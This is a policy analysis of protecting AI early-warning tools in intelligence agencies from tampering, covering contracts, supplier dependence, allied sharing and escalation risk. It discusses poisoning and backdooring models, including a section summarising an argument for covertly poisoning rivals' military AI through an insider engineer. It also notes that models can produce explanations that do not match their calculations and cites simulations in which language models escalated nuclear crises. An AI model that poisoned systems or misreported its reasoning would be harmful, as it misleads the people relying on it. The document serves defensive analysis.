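Britain has mostly left AI to existing laws and regulators. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires the intelligence services to keep personal data secure, with exemptions where national security requires them. A count of troop trains, for example, isn't personal data, so the Act does little to protect it from a rival state. A 2024 directive on dependable AI binds the Ministry of Defence, including Defence Intelligence, but not MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. The NCSC's technical security guidance and the government's code of practice on AI security are advisory.

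The Israeli government's 2023 AI policy favours guidance and rules for particular sectors over one general AI law. Israel's privacy law shields the security services from liability for reasonable intrusions in the course of their duties. All three governments may have classified directives on tampering. Their public laws mainly protect people from misuse of AI and data, and their national security exemptions leave each agency to decide how to protect its own tools.

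### Terms to put in a contract

A company that sells the same satellite images or traffic data to many customers isn't running a system for the agency, so a government security directive may not apply to its computers. The agency has to write protections into its contract with the company. The table lists five terms the border agency could ask for, with illustrative time limits.

| Term | What to ask for | How it can fail |
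|---|---|---|
| Data records | Where the training data came from, which older model the supplier used and who could change either | The supplier may not know |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for another 90 | An urgent security fix can't wait |
| Access for testing | The model's parameters, or at least a private copy to attack | The supplier may fear theft |
| Incident reporting | A report within 24 hours of a suspected break-in, even if nothing seems altered | The supplier may not notice the break-in |
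| Right to leave | The agency's data in a usable format and six more months of service | A replacement may fail the agency's tests |

The reporting term would have helped with the corrupted road-traffic feed in the earlier example. If the supplier had noticed the intruder after five days and reported it at once, the agency would have had to recalculate 20 suspect scores instead of 328.

The contract needs to define "material" changes, or the supplier will decide which ones count. If the model runs on the agency's own computers, the contract can require notice of any change to the model's files, and the agency can check for changes by comparing the files' hashes. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the agency has to rely on what the supplier tells it and on its own nightly rescoring of old reports. For urgent fixes, the supplier could give an hour's notice and let the agency choose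 between the new version and its fallback.

The model contract terms that Congress requested in the act cover data rights, competition and compatibility with other suppliers' products. These terms help with data records and the right to leave a supplier, but they don't have to cover incident reporting or notice of changes to AI models. NSPM-11 partly addresses notice of model changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

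An agency can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to its own tool. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court (Insurance Journal, 2026). NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. An agency that depends on one language model should therefore keep a second that has already passed the agency's tests.

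### Building or buying

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the US government depends on models that it didn't design and can't replicate. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he recommends managing that dependence through contracts, several competing suppliers and the government's own testing. American policy already favours buying AI over building it. MarketBeat's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, planned to use more private-sector tools rather than build costly ones. But NSPM-11 lets agencies build or customise AI where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons.

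A government can buy some parts of a warning tool and build others itself. The border agency can't train its own large language model, but it can build the small model that turns completed forms into a risk score. It should also own the indicator weights, alert threshold, past-crisis tests and provenance records. A supplier that controlled these could make a mistake and also decide whether the tool had passed its tests.

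Building the tool in-house removes a supplier but makes the agency depend more on a few of its own engineers. If only two people understand the scoring model, a rival could try to bribe them, and one may be the only person who reviews the other's work. A very small agency might be safer with a licensed model on its own network, provided someone else checks it.

A smaller government also has less bargaining power than the United States. It could buy jointly with allies and share the cost of testing, although one bad model could then mislead all of them.

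### The case for speed and the case for assurance

CIA director John Ratcliffe argued for fast adoption in a speech on 30 June 2026, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). Buying new technology for the whole agency had taken up to 24 months, and the security assessment then took at least nine more, by which time the technology was out of date. The CIA's new goal was to complete most purchases within six months, and it had made nearly 400 in that time. Ratcliffe compared the abilities of leading AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" and said rivals were trying to steal and manipulate American advances.

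Delaying a warning tool also means missing warnings. Suppose analysts miss 40% of attacks without a tool, 25% with a sound one and 60% with a compromised one, because they assume no attack is coming when it gives no alert. On average, the tool reduces missed attacks if the chance that it is compromised when an attack comes is below about 43% (0.25 + 0.35 × 0.43 ≈ 0.40). A cautious agency might reject a tool with a 10% chance of being compromised, even though it would miss fewer attacks on average by using it.

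But a rival that has compromised the tool may attack because it expects to achieve surprise. In an invented example, the tool is compromised in 10% of months, and an attack is seven times as likely in those months. About 44% of attacks would then come while the tool is compromised (0.7 ÷ 1.6), and the tool would do slightly more harm than good. An agency therefore can't judge the risk from how often tools are compromised in ordinary times.

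In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue for stricter assurance of military software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets or courses of action. They say such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", so a commander's final approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems. They propose purchasing standards for resistance to manipulation, more funding for testing, and human-readable records that accurately reflect how a model reached its answer. Such records may be hard to produce, because a model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match its calculations.

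The proposed changes to the directive concern targeting and the use of force, so they would not necessarily cover a tool that only warns. To close this gap, a government would have to name warning tools explicitly.

People also disagree about what NSPM-11 did to existing safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust the administration to do what it says. Nguyen wants Congress to write the assurance rules into law and fund independent evaluation.

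The agency can buy tools quickly with less risk to security if it separates paperwork from testing. Cutting a 24-month purchase to six months doesn't by itself weaken security, but cutting the nine-month assessment might. Ratcliffe didn't make clear whether the six months include it. The border agency could buy the tool quickly and run it beside its analysts for the first nine months. During that time, the tool could raise alerts for someone to check, but analysts couldn't use a low score as a reason to stop looking. They would get some benefit immediately, and a hidden fault would be less likely to cause a missed warning.

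### Sharing with allies

Allies can learn things that the agency can't. One may have a satellite overhead at a different hour, and another may have officers who speak the border dialect. But when allies share intelligence, reports from one bad source can look as if they came from several.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Germany passed the reports to the United States, where analysts relied heavily on them although American officers had little direct access to the defector. The claims were false, but they became part of the American case for war, and some also appeared in other governments' assessments.

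A warning tool could make the same mistake much faster. If three allies pass on one planted report about a field hospital without naming its origin, the tool may treat it as three separate reports. With the figures used earlier, its estimated probability of an attack would rise from 1% to 21%, instead of to 2.9%.

Agencies often refuse to name sources, even to allies, but they can share a code for each one. The agency that collected a report would calculate the code from the source's identity and a secret key, and every later copy would include it. Other agencies could then see that three reports came from the same source without learning who it was. This would fail if two agencies were unknowingly talking to the same person, since each would create its own code. Allies also need a way to recall reports, so that an agency that discovers a corrupted source can warn everyone who received that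 source's material.

Sharing models is riskier than sharing reports because one backdoor can affect every assessment. NSPM-11 directs American agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models, and Congress wants them to share model parameters where practical. Sharing saves money and lets several teams look for faults. For warning, though, at least one agency or ally should keep a different model with different news feeds. Otherwise, agreement between their assessments will be little evidence that the assessments are correct.

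An ally may also stop sharing data. The bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved would require that Ukraine and NATO members get early warning of Russian aggression. It would also require the director of national intelligence to notify Congress after restricting support to certain partners, but it wouldn't give those partners a right to the data, so a country that relies on American images for its border tool still needs another supplier.

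### How a false warning could lead to war

Corrupting a rival's warning tool may start a crisis that neither side wants. Suppose a third state plants evidence that triggers a false alarm in the border tool. The government calls up reserves as a precaution. The neighbour's tool detects the call-up and raises its risk score, so the neighbour moves troops forward. The first tool now detects real troop movements, so removing the planted evidence no longer ends the alarm.

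Discovering the tampering can be dangerous too. A government that finds a backdoor in its warning tool can't easily tell whether the rival put it there as insurance or is about to attack. If the government assumes an attack is coming, the backdoor will have caused an alarm even though the rival never used it.

The risk is most serious with nuclear weapons because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a missile attack is real. In November 1979 a training scenario ran on live computers at the US-Canadian air defence command and appeared to show a large Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers confirmed from satellites and radars that no missiles were coming. The false alarm was an accident, but an intruder could try to produce the same display.

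A news-based warning tool could add to this danger without any connection to nuclear weapons, because planted news and a radar fault might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose a radar signal is 1,000 times as likely during a missile attack as otherwise. If leaders put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 100,000, the signal raises it to about 1%, and they will probably suspect a fault. If planted news has already persuaded them that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same signal raises it to about 50%.

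States communicate in a crisis partly through visible actions, such as moving ships or recalling them. Probasco and colleagues, the CSET researchers who studied the Chinese military's AI purchases, argue that a military's growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could complicate earlier approaches to controlling escalation. China's military also sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers, so the people checking those systems may be the ones it trusts least.

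AI systems may recommend escalation even without tampering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which leading language models tended strongly to escalate in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. Simulations are weak evidence of what a government would do. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants IARPA to study how intelligence agencies' use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation.

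### The argument for poisoning a rival's AI

In a 2025 article from West Point's Lieber Institute, Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI, such as reconnaissance and targeting systems, before a war. Poisoned data could make an enemy's software misidentify American vehicles, or make its commanders distrust the software and return to slower human methods. The attack would cost little compared with finding and repairing the damage. The best but riskiest way to deliver it would be through an AI engineer working for the adversary.

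Conti believes such an operation would count as covert action under American law, so the president would have to approve it formally and notify Congress. Conti would also apply principles from the law of war in peacetime, as policy rather than legal duty. Under these principles, operations should target military systems, offer a concrete military advantage and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

Conti acknowledges that rivals might retaliate, and that the United States is especially vulnerable because it uses so much open, commercial and foreign data. A rival might also keep using a corrupted system, then blame Washington if the system killed civilians. Conti considers these risks acceptable if the operations have legal approval, careful targeting and ethical oversight.

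The case for poisoning is strongest for a targeting system in a war that has already begun, when making enemy missiles miss could save lives. It is much weaker for strategic warning. The article lists "increasing the risk of operational miscalculation" among the benefits of poisoning, but in a system used to judge whether a war is coming, a miscalculation might start one. Conti's own principle of avoiding excessive harm would then weigh against the operation, because a mistaken war could kill far more people than the poisoning saved.

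### Whether states could agree to hold back

Probasco and colleagues propose that the United States and China discuss the responsible use of AI decision-support systems. They consider binding commitments unlikely but think talks could help establish minimum technical standards and norms. For warning tools, these might include keeping records of where data came from and requiring people to check raw sensor data before acting on an alert. Each country could adopt such standards without revealing its warning indicators, and would benefit even if the other did not adopt them.

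In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement didn't cover the warnings on which that decision might depend. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for protecting warning tools. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if it saw signs of interference with its missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could explicitly include tampering with AI software as a form of interference.

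A ban on corrupting warning tools would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would be unlikely to notice one person writing 250 poisoned documents on a laptop. They would need access to the tool itself to look for tampering, and the tool is what each government most wants to hide. Even with access, current scanners could miss a backdoor. If inspectors found one, they would have to prove who put it there, and no agency had yet done that publicly for the November 2026 break-in.

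Promises to do something visible, such as announcing large exercises or missile launches in advance, are easier to check. Honest announcements also help a warning tool to interpret a build-up, although a state can announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, as Egypt did in 1973.

A ban would also have to distinguish deception of military targeting from deception of strategic warning. The law of war allows decoys, camouflage and false information, and armies are unlikely to give them up. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception against Chinese sensors. But a warning tool that counts tanks near the border can also count a decoy meant to attract a missile. If targeting and warning systems use the same image-recognition model, poisoning the model to deceive one also affects the other, even if the attacker didn't intend it.

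The limits of a non-interference agreement would be much clearer for nuclear warning systems than for tools that analyse newspapers and commercial images. States could promise not to interfere with the satellites, radars and communication links used to detect missile launches, or with the software that processes their data. Even these limits would be imperfect, because some satellites and links also serve ordinary military operations.

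Rivals sometimes gain from keeping each other's warning systems accurate. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to monitor missile-warning data in case the change to the year 2000 caused computer errors. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened.

Whether a state benefits from restraint depends on how likely it is to attack and how much it would lose in an accidental war. Suppose corrupting a rival's warning tool is worth 20 units to a state that later attacks. If the state never attacks, the corrupted tool adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accidental war in which it would lose 1,000 units, an expected loss of 1 unit. The state expects to gain from corrupting the tool only if it thinks it is more than about 5% likely to attack. If the accidental war would be nuclear and the loss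 100,000 units, that threshold rises to about 83%.

Most states have no plan to attack a particular rival, so they would usually be better off if that rival's warning tool worked. A state that has decided to attack, however, would have good reason to sign an agreement and then break it secretly, since the other side might relax its checks. Restraint can therefore make false alarms less likely, but an agency can't count on it to prevent the surprise attack that its tool is supposed to detect.
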